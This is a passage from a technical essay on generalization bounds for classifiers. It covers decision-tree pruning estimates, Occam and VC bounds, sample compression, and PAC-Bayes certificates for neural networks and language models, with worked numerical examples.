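C4.5 only has to compare its two predictions, 3.27 and 2.51, so it would make the same choice if both were half as large. Weiss and Indurkhya, in *Decision Tree Pruning*, say more generally that the size of the error estimates is not critical for selecting a tree, as long as they rank the candidates correctly. But a certificate depends on the size of the estimate. If an operator reads the 15.7% in the example as a limit on how often the new leaf will be wrong, a correct pruning decision doesn't make that limit true.

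A related calculation for pruning rules takes a pessimistic limit on each rule's accuracy over the training data. Lecture notes by Riddle (1998) describe it as "not statistically valid, but found useful in practice".

A nearly correct estimate can also lead to a poor choice. In *A Further Study of Pruning Methods in Decision Tree Induction*, Esposito, Malerba and Semeraro consider 1,024 training examples with 20 random yes-or-no features and labels assigned at random to two classes. A tree with 990 leaves can classify all the examples correctly, but its true error is 50%. Pessimistic error pruning gives the tree 495 corrected errors, or 48%. It would be sensible to replace the whole tree with a single leaf, but the leaf has 512.5 corrected errors, just above the tree's 495 plus its standard error of 16, so the method does not prune the tree to one leaf.

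### Penalties with a proof

Yishay Mansour's *Pessimistic Decision Tree Pruning Based on Tree Size* (1997) proposed a pruning rule with an explicit penalty for branch size. According to Frank, Mansour's experiments showed little practical difference between this rule and C4.5's. The paper did not bound the pruned tree's true error. *A Fast, Bottom-Up Decision Tree Pruning Algorithm with Near-Optimal Generalization* (Kearns and Mansour, 1998) gave a guarantee for a closely related algorithm.

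Their algorithm assumes that the same sample may have served to grow the tree. It works upward from the leaves, and at each node v it prunes the branch if

training error of the branch + α ≥ training error of a single leaf

Both error rates cover only the examples that reach v. When the questions concern n yes-or-no features, the penalty is

α = c · √( ((ℓ + s) · ln n + ln(m/δ)) / m_v )

Here ℓ is the depth of v, s is the number of nodes in the branch, m is the total number of training examples, m_v is the number that reach v, and c is a constant greater than 1. The penalty rises with ℓ and s because training has more alternatives to choose from at deeper positions and with larger branches. It falls as more examples reach v.

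The proof shows that, with probability at least 1−δ, this penalty exceeds any advantage that selection alone could give a branch. When this holds, any branch the algorithm keeps has a lower true error than the single leaf. The algorithm therefore never keeps a branch that the best pruning would remove, so it can only err by pruning too much. Overpruning adds a limited amount of error, because the algorithm removes a branch only when its advantage on the training data is at most α. Ignoring logarithmic factors and the depth of the tree, the pruned tree's true error exceeds that of the best pruning by at most an amount proportional to √(s*/m), where s* is the size of the best pruning.

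Kearns and Mansour also proved a version that compares the result with every possible pruning. This helps when the best pruning is large but a much smaller one is almost as accurate, because the added error then depends mainly on the smaller tree's size and how much less accurate it is than the best one.

The penalty is severe for small branches. Suppose a tree is grown from 1,000 examples with 20 features, and δ is 5%. If 16 examples reach a five-node branch at depth two, the penalty α is 1.39, even with c set to 1, which is lower than the proof requires. Two error rates can't differ by more than 1, so the algorithm would always prune this branch. About 3,100 examples would have to reach it for the penalty to fall to ten percentage points. C4.5's rule, by contrast, can keep a branch based on four examples. *Optimistic Pruning* also notes that the penalty leads the algorithm to overprune.

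The guarantee compares the pruned tree with the best pruning of the same original tree. Nobody knows the true error of that best pruning, so a user can't work out from the guarantee how often the pruned tree will fail. Mansour and McAllester's *Generalization Bounds for Decision Trees* gives an upper limit on the true error itself, and a user can compute this limit from the training data. The limit is the training error plus a penalty that depends on the number of bits needed to write down the tree. It holds for every tree at once, including whichever one training selects.

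## What makes a training-error bound valid?

For a bound computed from training data to be valid, it must be unlikely that any classifier the learner might have chosen has a failure rate on new data above its limit. Mansour and McAllester's limit meets this requirement because it holds for every tree at once, whereas the binomial bound covers only a classifier fixed before training.

### Dividing δ among the candidates

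Suppose a developer will choose among N classifiers, all listed before anyone draws the training sample. The developer computes a binomial bound for each one, using δ/N in place of δ, so each limit is false with probability less than δ/N. By the union bound, the chance of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their chances. The chance that any of the N limits is false is therefore less than N · δ/N, which is δ. With confidence 1−δ, all N limits are true together, and the developer can pick any of the classifiers for any reason. For a classifier c with k errors on m training examples, the result is

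true error of c ≤ the largest p for which Tail(m, k, p) ≥ δ/N

With 1,000 guessers and a δ of 5%, δ/N is 0.005%. The best guesser made three errors on 20 examples, so its limit rises from 34% to about 60%. The new limit is correct because the guesser is wrong half the time. Only a guesser with at most one error would now get a limit below 50%. The chance that any of the 1,000 makes so few errors is 2%, which is within the 5% the developer accepted.

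The same substitution works in the looser formulas. The square-root form becomes

true error of c ≤ k/m + √((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / (2m))

The limit depends on the number of candidates only through its logarithm, so a long list raises it only slightly when there are many examples. If a filter makes no errors on 10,000 messages, the limit on its failure rate is 0.03% if it was the only candidate, 0.10% if it was one of a thousand and 0.17% if it was one of a million.

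### The Occam bound

The shares of δ don't have to be equal. Before seeing the data, the developer can give each classifier c a weight P(c), with weights that sum to at most one, and use δP(c) as its allowed failure probability. Langford calls the result the Occam's Razor bound, after the advice to prefer simple explanations, and traces looser versions of it back to 1987. With confidence 1−δ, every classifier c satisfies

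true error of c ≤ the largest p for which Tail(m, k, p) ≥ δP(c)

The proof takes four steps:

1. Take one classifier c with a positive weight. Since c does not depend on the sample, the binomial bound applies to it, and its limit is false with probability less than δP(c).
2. By the union bound, the probability that at least one classifier has a false limit is less than the sum of δP(c) over all of them.
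3. The weights sum to at most one, so this sum is at most δ.
4. On at least a share 1−δ of samples, then, no limit is false. The learner can look at the sample and choose any classifier, and the limit for that classifier is true.

A classifier with zero weight gets a limit of 100%, which no failure rate can exceed. The list of classifiers can be infinite, as long as the weights sum to at most one.

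Langford puts "prior" in quotation marks because P doesn't have to express anyone's beliefs. A badly chosen prior raises the limits but doesn't invalidate them. In his example, a classifier makes 38 errors on 100 examples. The range for its true error widens from 30–47% to 26–51% if the examples are training data and the classifier had a prior weight of 0.1.

The developer can lower the limit a lot by correctly predicting which guesser will make the fewest errors, and a wrong prediction raises it only slightly. Suppose the developer gives half the prior to one favorite guesser and divides the rest equally among the other 999. If the favorite makes three errors, its limit is 38% instead of 60%. If another guesser does best with three errors, its limit rises only from 59.8% to 61.6%. The 38% limit would be too low here, but a favorite named in advance very rarely makes so few errors.

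### A price per bit

When a set of classifiers is too large for anyone to write down the weights one by one, a code can supply them. Suppose each classifier has a description in bits, and no description is the beginning of another. A classifier whose description has L bits can then have the weight P(c) = 2^(−L), because for any such code these weights sum to at most one. The term ln(1/P(c)) becomes L · ln 2, so each bit adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the ln(1/δ) in the formulas.

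For a classifier with no training errors, the limit is

true error of c ≤ 1 − 2^(−(L + log₂(1/δ)) / m)

The bound is below 50% only if L + log₂(1/δ) is less than m. At 95% confidence, the classifier's description must be at least 4.4 bits shorter than the number of training examples. Since m yes-or-no labels take m bits to write down, the bound is useful only if the description is shorter than the list of training labels the classifier reproduces.

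For the decision trees with 20 yes-or-no features, one possible code uses one bit at each node to mark it as a question or a leaf, another 4.3 bits at each question to name its feature, and one bit at each leaf to give its class. The 990-leaf tree that fitted 1,024 random labels takes about 7,240 bits, so the limit on its failure rate is 99.3%, whereas Quinlan's pessimistic method gave 48%. A ten-leaf tree that classified all 1,024 examples correctly would take 68 bits, and its limit would be 4.8%.

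A learning algorithm's choices can also serve as a code for the classifier. If its options at each step have a fixed order, a record such as "second choice, third choice, first choice" is enough to reconstruct the classifier. Langford and Avrim Blum called the resulting limits microchoice bounds. Langford computed them for decision trees on 13 UCI datasets, and none was vacuous.

For a neural network, the description can be a compressed file. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) explains how to apply the Occam bound: train the network, measure its training error, compress the network and put the file size into the bound. Because a file's contents don't show where it ends, Wilson adds a small term, twice the logarithm of the file's length. The developer must choose the file format before seeing the data, but can use any training method.

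Simplicity has no special role in the proof, despite the bound's name. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) points out that a classifier with a short description in one code can have a long one in another. A developer could reserve a one-bit description for one enormous network, if its weights were already fixed, and the bound would add only 0.69 for it. Short descriptions get lower limits because there are few of them, and a thousand very complicated classifiers add no more to the bound than a thousand simple ones.

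### How much the Occam bound can be improved

Langford proved that the Occam bound can't be much improved without further information about the problem, even though the union bound it relies on is only an inequality. For every prior, sample size, error count k and δ, there is a learning problem in which, with probability at least δ − δ², some classifier makes at most k training errors and has a true error at least as high as its limit. With a δ of 5%, that probability is at least 4.75%.

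In his construction, each classifier outputs the value of a single feature. Each feature disagrees with the label just often enough that the classifier's true error equals its limit for k errors, and the features' errors are independent. With 1,000 equally weighted classifiers, 20 examples and three errors, every classifier has a true error of 59.8%. Each then has a 0.005% chance of making three errors or fewer, and the chance that at least one does so is 4.9%. If the limit for three errors were 55% instead, and every classifier had a true error just above that, at least one would make three errors or fewer on 24% of samples. A developer who picked the classifier with the fewest errors would get a false limit on each of those samples.

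Langford stresses that further information can greatly lower the limit. If the 1,000 guessers were copies of one another, they would all err on the same examples, and the original limit of 34% would be valid for all of them. Classifiers in practice fall between copies and independent guessers. Some bounds use the overlap between classifiers, and others use the distribution of their error rates. PAC-Bayes bounds limit the average error of a distribution over classifiers. Sample compression bounds use the fact that some classifiers depend on only a few training examples.

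### Infinite classes

Suppose a fixed program gives each message a suspicion score, and training only chooses the threshold above which the filter flags a message. There are infinitely many thresholds, too many for a prior to give each one a positive weight. But on m messages with different scores, the thresholds can produce only m + 1 patterns of flags, because two thresholds that lie between the same two neighboring scores flag the same messages. The growth function Π(m) is the largest number of patterns that a class of classifiers can produce on m examples.

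The developer can't simply divide δ among the patterns, because they depend on which messages are in the sample. In 1971 Vapnik and Chervonenkis got around this by imagining a second sample. The argument is simplest for classifiers with no training errors. Suppose some classifier has no errors on the m training examples but a true error above ε. On a second sample of m examples, it would make at least εm/2 errors with a probability of at least one half, provided εm is 8 or more. Now mix the two samples and divide them again at random. If a pattern has r errors among the 2m examples, the chance that all r fall in the second half is at most 2^(−r). Since there are at most Π(2m) patterns, the union bound gives

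Pr[some classifier with no training errors has true error above ε] ≤ 2 · Π(2m) · 2^(−εm/2)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives, with confidence 1−δ,

true error ≤ 2 · (log₂ Π(2m) + log₂(2/δ)) / m

With 10,000 training messages, Π(20,000) is 20,001 for the threshold filter, and its base-2 logarithm is 14.3. At 95% confidence, log₂(2/δ) is 5.3, so the limit is 2 · 19.6 / 10,000, or 0.39%.

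The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, summarises how fast the growth function rises. It is the largest number of examples that the class can label in every possible way. For the thresholds it is 1, because no threshold can flag the lower-scoring of two messages and pass the higher-scoring one. If the VC dimension is d, then Π(m) is at most (em/d)^d for any m of at least d, where e is 2.718. This grows far more slowly than 2^m, the number of all possible labellings. A filter that compares a weighted sum of n features with a threshold has a VC dimension of n + 1. With no errors on 10,000 training messages, the limits at 95% confidence are:

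| Class of filters | VC dimension | Limit on true error |
|---|---|---|
| One filter, fixed in advance | 0 | 0.03% (binomial bound) |
| Threshold on a fixed score | 1 | 0.39% |
| Weighted sum of 10 features | 11 | 2.8% |
| Weighted sum of 100 features | 101 | 18% |
| Weighted sum of 1,000 features | 1,001 | vacuous |

For weighted sums, the VC dimension is about the same as the number of adjustable parameters, but this is not true in general. Sterkenburg and colleagues give the example of the sine curves sin(αx), which have a single parameter α. With a large enough α, a curve can fit any labels on suitably placed points, so the VC dimension is infinite. They also state the central theorem of the subject, that small gaps between training error and true error are guaranteed for every distribution if and only if the class has finite capacity, which for two labels means finite VC dimension.

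### Testing on the examples the classifier did not need

Some learning algorithms use all the training examples but produce a classifier that depends on only a few of them. A support vector machine, for example, draws the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two classes. Only the examples nearest the boundary, the support vectors, determine where it lies. Training on the support vectors alone would give the same classifier.

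Suppose s of the m examples are enough to reconstruct the classifier. If someone had named those s examples by their positions in the list before drawing the data, the other m − s would be an ordinary test set. In fact the algorithm chose them after seeing the data, so the developer has to allow for every choice it could have made. There are C(m, s) ways to choose s examples and m possible values of s below m. Dividing δ equally among the sizes, and then among the choices of each size, gives the sample compression bound. If the classifier makes k errors on the remaining examples, then with confidence 1−δ

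true error ≤ the largest p for which Tail(m − s, k, p) ≥ δ / (m · C(m, s))

Littlestone and Warmuth introduced sample compression bounds in 1986. Langford's version of the theorem, as printed, uses m trials instead of m − s, which makes the limit slightly too low. *Sample Compression Unleashed* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2024) uses the correct number.

If 20 of 10,000 training examples determine a classifier and it makes no errors on the other 9,980, the upper bound on its failure rate is 1.5% at 95% confidence. If it made no errors on a fresh test set of 9,980 examples, the bound would be 0.03%. Nearly all of the difference comes from the number of ways to choose the 20 examples, since specifying the choice takes about ten bits per example.

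Some classifiers need extra information as well as examples. A rule that splits messages on one feature, at the value found in a particular training message, also needs the feature's name and the direction of the split. The bound includes a penalty for this information, as the Occam bound does. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) lists decision trees and the perceptron, an early forerunner of neural networks, among the methods that fit the framework.

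When Langford applied the bound to support vector machines, it didn't work well. Ordinary training isn't designed to keep the number of essential examples small. Pick-To-Learn, a method from 2024, is designed to do this for almost any learner, including neural networks. Starting with an initial model, it finds the training example on which the model does worst, adds it to a small set and retrains on that set. It repeats these steps until the model makes no errors on the examples outside the set.

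Bazinet and colleagues used Pick-To-Learn to train networks to distinguish pairs of handwritten digits. For zeros and eights, it needed only about 92 of the 10,597 training images. These networks had a test error of 0.25%, compared with 0.22% for networks trained on every image. At 99% confidence, the sample compression bound was 5.0%. They also trained DistilBERT, a language model with 66 million parameters, to classify product reviews as positive or negative. The bound's formula does not include the number of parameters. A Chernoff-type version of the bound gave a limit of 13.9%, and the test error was 5.6%.

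A tighter bound holds when the algorithm's selection is stable, meaning that if it selects a set T from the full data, it also selects T from any part of the data that contains T. Pick-To-Learn has this property, which rules out many of the choices that the general bound allows for. *Preferent Compression Bounds Are Tight* (Paccagnan and Tirlea, 2026) gives a short proof of the best known bound for such algorithms, which depends only on m, s and δ. For 92 of 10,597 images at 99% confidence, the formula gives about 1.2% instead of 5.0%. Bazinet and colleagues report 1.04% from an earlier version of this bound, but the formula they print gives about 1.25%. Paccagnan and Tirlea also prove that stability alone cannot give a better bound. For every sample size and δ, they construct stable algorithms for which the bound fails on a share of samples arbitrarily close to δ.

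### Networks that fit random labels

Modern neural networks often have many more parameters than training examples. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, VC bounds for networks grow at least as fast as the number of parameters and are often vacuous for such networks. If training reaches only a small part of the functions a network can represent, a bound based on that smaller class might still be useful.

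Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested this hope. They took CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 training images in ten classes, and replaced every label with a random one. They then trained the same networks with the same settings. A version of the Inception network with 1,649,402 parameters classified every training image "correctly" in both cases:

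| Training labels | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| True | 0% | 14% |
| Random | 0% | 90% |

Random labels slowed training only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, a larger dataset with 1,000 classes, a network reproduced 95% of about a million random labels.

A bound that depends only on the architecture, the training method, the number of examples and the number of training errors is the same for both rows of the table, because all four are the same. It has to be at least 90% to be true for random labels, so it is almost useless for the network with an error of 14%. The same reasoning applies to bounds based on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of classifiers can fit random labels on the sample at hand.

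Zhang and colleagues could not explain the difference by regularization (techniques that discourage overfitting) either. Inception's test error was 11% with two common techniques, varying the training images and penalising large weights, and 14% without them, which is still far better than chance. They also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can reproduce any labels on n examples with d inputs each. For CIFAR-10 this is about 103,000 parameters, a sixteenth of what Inception had.

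The experiment does not rule out bounds that depend on which classifier training produced. Writing out Inception's parameters at 32 bits each takes 53 million bits, so the Occam bound for the uncompressed network is vacuous. A network trained on true labels may compress to a much smaller file. But one that reproduces random labels will almost certainly need about 166,000 bits or more, because there are 10^50,000 ways to label the images and too few short descriptions to cover more than a tiny fraction of them. With 50,000 examples and no training errors, this gives an Occam limit of at least 90%, which agrees with the true error.

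This is the core of Wilson's reply to Zhang and colleagues. In a later version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues proposed that any good measure of generalization should distinguish natural labels from random ones. Wilson argues that Occam and PAC-Bayes bounds do this, while VC dimension and Rademacher complexity do not, and that understanding deep learning never required rethinking generalization. The mathematics was already available, as Wilson says, but it gives a useful bound only for networks that someone has managed to compress, and the random-label experiment doesn't show how far a network trained on natural labels can be compressed.

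### The limits of uniform convergence

After the random-label experiment, many researchers looked for smaller classes containing only the networks that training tends to find, such as those whose weights stay close to their starting values. Their bounds relied on uniform convergence, which means the training error is close to the true error for every classifier in the class at once.

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that some of these bounds got worse with more data. They trained five-layer networks on handwritten digits, updating the weights after each example. As the sample size m grew, the test error fell roughly as m^(−0.43), but two prominent bounds rose at least as fast as m^0.68, because the weights moved farther from their starting values. This problem was milder when each update used a larger batch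 of examples.

They then proved that choosing a smaller class can't always help. In their simplest example, each input has a short signal part that reveals the label and a long noise part, with many more noise dimensions than training examples. The classifier is a weighted sum, and training adds up the examples, each multiplied by its label of +1 or −1. The weights therefore contain the signal and also the noise from every training example. Multiplying the classifier's output by the true label gives a score that is positive when the answer is correct:

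- On a new example, the signal contributes 4 to the score. The noise contributes almost nothing, because random vectors in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular.
- On a training example, the noise matches its own copy in the weights and adds about 32, for a score of about 36.
- If someone reverses the noise in a training example but keeps its signal and label, the score is about 4 − 32, or −28, and the classifier gets it wrong.

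Reversing the noise throughout the training set produces a dataset on which the classifier is always wrong, even though its true error is almost zero. This reversed dataset is as likely to be drawn as the original. A uniform convergence bound can ignore a share δ of possible samples, but it has to ignore the same ones for every classifier, so the samples it must cover always include some classifier's reversed dataset. On that dataset, the gap between the classifier's empirical error and true error is nearly 100%. The bound is therefore almost vacuous, even if the class contains only classifiers that training produces and all of them have a tiny true error. Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a two-layer network that they trained to distinguish points on two spheres of slightly different sizes.

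A certificate needs only an upper bound on the failure rate. In the reversed dataset the classifier looks much worse than it is, which would never produce a false certificate. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their result would not apply to a purely one-sided bound, but say that existing tools are hard to make one-sided. For example, Langford shows that the prior used in the Occam bound also gives a lower limit with the same penalty. A tight Occam bound for these classifiers would therefore imply a tight two-sided bound, which Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem rules out. They also say that their results leave open whether uniform convergence could work when training includes explicit regularization.

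Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, replied that one can apply uniform convergence to a different classifier and then relate that classifier to the original. In the example above, removing the noise from the weights leaves a simpler classifier that makes nearly the same predictions on new data and belongs to a class with small gaps between training error and error on new data. Nagarajan and Kolter had noted that this simpler classifier has a good bound, but did not think the bound would fully explain why the original works. A certificate for the original also requires a bound on how much worse it can be than the simpler classifier.

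More recent work has raised doubts about using such bounds to explain deep learning. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, showed that many measures computed from trained networks are fragile. A change to the learning rate or the variant of the training algorithm that barely affects a network's performance can reverse a measure's trend as the data grow. This makes the measures poor guides to which network will perform better, but a valid bound stays valid even if its value varies erratically. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, see the field moving towards accurate predictions of average behavior instead of rigorous worst-case bounds. Such a prediction may be much closer to a network's true error than any bound from its training data, but without a stated δ it isn't a certificate.

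Sterkenburg and colleagues disagree with Wilson about how much the Occam and PAC-Bayes bounds explain. They argue that these bounds are tight only when the classifiers that fit the data are also compressible under the chosen prior, and that expecting this amounts to an assumption about the world. That is a fair objection to using the bounds to explain why networks succeed, but a developer who wants a certificate doesn't have to make the assumption, because the file size and training error can both be measured. If the data have no simple pattern, the file will be large or the training error high, and the bound will be high but still valid.

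## Can PAC-Bayes bounds certify neural networks?

The Occam bound has a penalty for every bit of a network's description, and writing down each weight exactly takes many bits. Most of that precision makes little difference, because a trained network usually gives the same answers after small changes to its weights. A PAC-Bayes bound therefore covers the average error of a whole region of similar networks, with a penalty that depends on how precisely training had to locate the region. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) describes such bounds as an extension of the union bound to sets of classifiers of any size, including continuous ones.

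### The theorem

The theorem involves two probability distributions over classifiers. The developer fixes the prior P before seeing the data and then uses the data to choose a second distribution, Q. Despite the name "PAC-Bayes", Q doesn't have to come from Bayes' rule. For m i.i.d. examples, with confidence 1−δ, every Q satisfies

kl(training error of Q ‖ true error of Q) ≤ (KL(Q ‖ P) + ln(2√m/δ)) / m

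The training error of Q is the average fraction of the m examples that classifiers drawn from Q get wrong, and the true error of Q is the average of their true errors. The lower-case kl is the divergence between two coins whose probabilities of heads are these two errors, as in the Chernoff bound. The term ln(2√m/δ) grows as the confidence level 1 − δ rises, and it is about 9 for 55,000 examples at 95% confidence.

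KL(Q ‖ P) measures how far Q is from the prior P, as the average of ln(Q(c)/P(c)) over classifiers c drawn from Q. Suppose the prior gives 1,000 guessers equal probability. If Q puts all its probability on one of them, KL(Q ‖ P) is ln 1,000, or 6.9, the same penalty as in the union bound. If Q is spread evenly over 100 guessers, the penalty is only ln 10, or 2.3. A Gaussian prior over network weights gives every exact setting a probability of zero, so the penalty would be infinite for a single network but can still be small if Q is spread over a region around it.

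### Why the theorem holds

The proof applies Markov's inequality once, to an average over the prior, and then uses a change-of-measure inequality to move from the prior to Q.

1. Take one classifier with true error p, and let k be its number of errors on the sample. Consider the average of e^(m·kl(k/m ‖ p)) over all possible samples. When each value is multiplied by its binomial probability, every factor containing p cancels, which leaves the sum of C(m, k)·(k/m)^k·(1−k/m)^(m−k) over all k. Each term is the probability of some event, so the sum is at most m + 1. A more careful estimate by Maurer in 2004 reduced this to 2√m.
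2. Now average over classifiers drawn from P as well. P does not depend on the sample, so the order of the two averages doesn't matter, and the result is still at most 2√m. By Markov's inequality, on at least a share 1−δ of samples, the average over P alone is at most 2√m/δ.
3. For any quantity f that varies between classifiers, the change of measure gives: average of f under Q ≤ KL(Q ‖ P) + ln(average of e^f under P). This follows from reweighting the average under P by P(c)/Q(c), and from the fact that the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average. Setting f to m·kl(k/m ‖ p) and using step 2 bounds its average under Q by KL(Q ‖ P) + ln(2√m/δ).
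4. Because kl is convex, the divergence between the average training error and the average true error is at most the average divergence. Dividing by m gives the theorem.

Step 3 involves no randomness, so it holds for every Q at once, and the developer can choose Q after looking at the data. But Step 2 fails if P depends on the sample.

### A worked example

The theorem limits the distance between the training error and the true error, so a computer has to search for the largest true error within that limit. Dziugaite and Roy (2017) did this in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* for networks that classified handwritten digits as 0–4 or 5–9. They used 55,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection, and one of their networks had 471,000 parameters.

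They first trained the network in the usual way. They then replaced each weight with a Gaussian and adjusted its center w and variance s to make the bound as low as possible. The prior was also Gaussian, with the same variance λ for every weight, centered on the random value w₀ at which training had started. That center is legitimate because the starting values do not depend on the data. They chose λ after training from a list fixed in advance, with a union bound to allow for the choice. Each weight then contributes to the divergence

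½ · (s/λ − 1 − ln(s/λ) + (w − w₀)²/λ)

A weight that has no effect on the network's output can keep its prior center and variance, in which case it adds nothing to the penalty. The penalty comes from weights whose center training had to move or whose variance it had to reduce. For this network the total was 5,144 nats, or about 7,400 bits, which is less than a fiftieth of a bit per parameter.

The randomised network had a training error of 2.8%. With δ at 5%, the right-hand side of the theorem is (5,144 + 9.1)/55,000, or 0.0937. The remaining task is to find where the divergence reaches this value:

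| Candidate true error p | kl(2.8% ‖ p) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.039 |
| 15% | 0.083 |
| 16% | 0.0931 |
| 16.1% | 0.0940 |
| 20% | 0.134 |

The limit is therefore about 16.1%. Dziugaite and Roy report the same figure at 96.5% confidence, using a formula with slightly different smaller terms. The square-root form would give 24.4%. The randomised network's error on test images was 3.4%.

Nearly all of the gap comes from the divergence. If the divergence were zero, the same calculation would give 3.1%. Increasing the confidence level from 95% to 99.9999% would raise the limit by only about 0.02 percentage points.

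Dziugaite and Roy trained six networks of different sizes on the true labels and got bounds from 16.1% to 22.3%. They also trained one on random labels. Its divergence was 201,131, and its bound was vacuous, as it must be for labels that no classifier can predict. The bound thus separates true labels from random ones, the two cases that Zhang and colleagues had used to show the weakness of earlier bounds.

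### A randomised or compressed classifier

The 16.1% bound applies to a network that draws new weights from Q for every image. Few developers would deploy such a network. They would deploy the one from ordinary training, which had a test error of 1.8%, but the theorem does not bound that network's error. Even the network at the center of Q could in principle have any error, because a single point has probability zero under a Gaussian and does not affect the average error over Q.

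Simple arguments extend the guarantee to some other classifiers, but with weaker bounds. Suppose many networks drawn from Q vote on each image. With two classes, the vote is wrong only if at least half of the networks are wrong, so its true error is at most twice the networks' average true error, and therefore at most 32.2%. If the developer draws one network from Q and keeps it, Markov's inequality shows only that its true error has at most a 50% chance of being 32.2% or more.

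The alternative is to put all of Q on one classifier c with a short description. KL(Q ‖ P) is then ln(1/P(c)), and the theorem becomes the Occam bound with an extra ln(2√m). This classifier is deterministic, but it is usually a compressed version of the developer's original network. Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, object that a tight bound for the compressed network may give no information about the original, because the two may behave differently.

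### Priors learned from part of the data

The prior must not depend on the examples used to compute the bound, but it can depend on other examples. A developer can split the data, train a network on the first part, center the prior on that network and compute the bound from the second part alone. Q can still depend on both parts. The divergence can be very small because the prior is close to a good network, but m counts only the examples in the second part, and a smaller m loosens the bound.

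*Bound to Disagree* shows how small the divergence between the prior and the posterior can be. For a network that classifies the photographs in CIFAR-10, it used 60% or 70% of the training data for the prior. The divergence was 1.62, about the same penalty as for picking one of five equally weighted classifiers. The bound was 14.0% at 99% confidence, and the randomised network's test error was 11.3%. For MNIST, it used 20% of the data for the prior, and the divergence was 4.68, equivalent to picking one of about a hundred classifiers. The bound was 2.3% and the test error was 0.8%.

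Almost all the learning in these examples used data that the bound leaves out. If Q equals P, the divergence is zero, and the calculation is a test of the prior on held-out examples, with ln(2√m/δ) in place of ln(1/δ). A low PAC-Bayes bound with a learned prior is therefore weak evidence that training data can certify a network. The same researchers tried compression after pretraining on half of CIFAR-10 and found that the later training improved the network only marginally, if at all.

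A pretrained model from another company can also supply the prior, as long as it wasn't trained on the examples used to compute the bound. Its training data are normally different, but if those examples come from a public dataset, a developer often can't check whether they were included.

### From digits to language models

Dziugaite and Roy's result led other researchers to look for bounds on larger networks and tighter bounds on small ones. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2019) compressed trained networks with standard tools and put the compressed size into the bound. This gave the first non-vacuous guarantees for realistic networks on ImageNet. A random guess among ImageNet's 1,000 classes is wrong 99.9% of the time, so a non-vacuous bound can still allow the network to fail on nearly every image.

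Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2021) trained randomised networks directly on PAC-Bayes bounds, with priors learned from part of the data. Lotfi and colleagues (2022) concentrated on compression. Instead of adjusting every weight, they trained a short list of numbers, which a fixed random map spreads over all the weights, and then rounded and encoded the list. Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, collect figures from these papers. For MNIST, together with Dziugaite and Roy's own figures for their smallest bound, they are:

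| Year | Classifier covered | Bound on error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Randomised network, two groups of digits | 16.1% | 3.4% |
| 2019 | Compressed network, ten digits | about 46% | about 1% |
| 2021 | Randomised network, ten digits, learned prior | about 2.3% | about 1.4% |
| 2022 | Compressed network, ten digits | 11.6% | about 1% |

The 2021 bound is within a percentage point of the test error, but MNIST is an easy dataset. The 2022 method gave an error bound of about 58% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, its bound was 94.6%, just below the 99% error of random guessing.

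In 2024 Lotfi and colleagues published two papers with bounds for language models, including GPT-2 and LLaMA2. The second treats individual tokens (words or pieces of words), instead of whole documents, as examples. According to Than and Phan, Lotfi and colleagues obtained the bounds in both papers by quantising, compressing or fine-tuning the models, so the guarantees cover modified versions.

These bounds also apply to a different quantity, the language model's loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The theorem requires a loss with an upper limit, and this one has none, so Lotfi and colleagues capped it by mixing the model's predictions with a small share of uniform guessing.

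A limit on loss per token gives little information about failures. If a model's top choice for the next token is wrong, the right token had a probability of at most one half, so the loss was at least ln 2, or about 0.69. The share of wrong top choices is therefore at most the average loss divided by 0.69. For GPT-2 and LLaMA2 on ordinary text, the average loss is well above 0.69, so this argument gives no limit below 100%. Next-token loss also does not measure whether an answer is false or harmful.

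### Networks left as they are

Since 2025 several papers have tried to bound the error of the original network. Than and Phan report bounds on classification error for 30 unmodified ImageNet networks from a public library. For a Vision Transformer with 304 million parameters, their bound is 30.0% at 95% confidence, and the test error is 20.3%.

Their formula divides the space of images into 200 regions and adds a margin to the training error. The margin depends on how the training images are spread over the regions but not on the network. With their best choice of regions, it is 26.5 percentage points. (Nine of the 30 rows in their table show other differences, apparently because some entries are in the wrong rows.)

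The theorem behind this formula cannot be right. It assumes only i.i.d. examples and a bounded loss, so it would also have to hold for a program that stores every training image with its label and gives the same label to every other image. That program has zero training error, so the formula would limit its true error to 26.5%, but its true error is close to 99.9%. The same problem arises with a real network that Zhang and colleagues trained to reproduce 95% of random labels on ImageNet. The formula would limit its true error to about 31.5%, but no classifier can get its error on new random labels below 99.9%.

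Than and Phan's proof is wrong because it fixes the trained network and then treats the training examples as fresh draws from the distribution, the same mistake C4.5 makes with the cases at a leaf. *Bound to Disagree* uses the formula as a baseline without mentioning the problem. The limits it gets, 86.6% on MNIST and 90.6% on CIFAR-10, would be useless for ten-class tasks even if the proof were valid.

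The method in *Bound to Disagree* itself is sound. It bounds the original network through a surrogate, a second classifier that is easier to certify:

true error of original ≤ true error of surrogate + rate at which the two disagree

The original classifier's error rate is at most the surrogate's error rate plus the rate at which the two disagree, because the original can be wrong only if the surrogate is also wrong or the two give different answers. A PAC-Bayes, compression or sample compression bound limits the surrogate's error rate. A binomial or similar bound limits the disagreement rate, using fresh examples that don't need labels.

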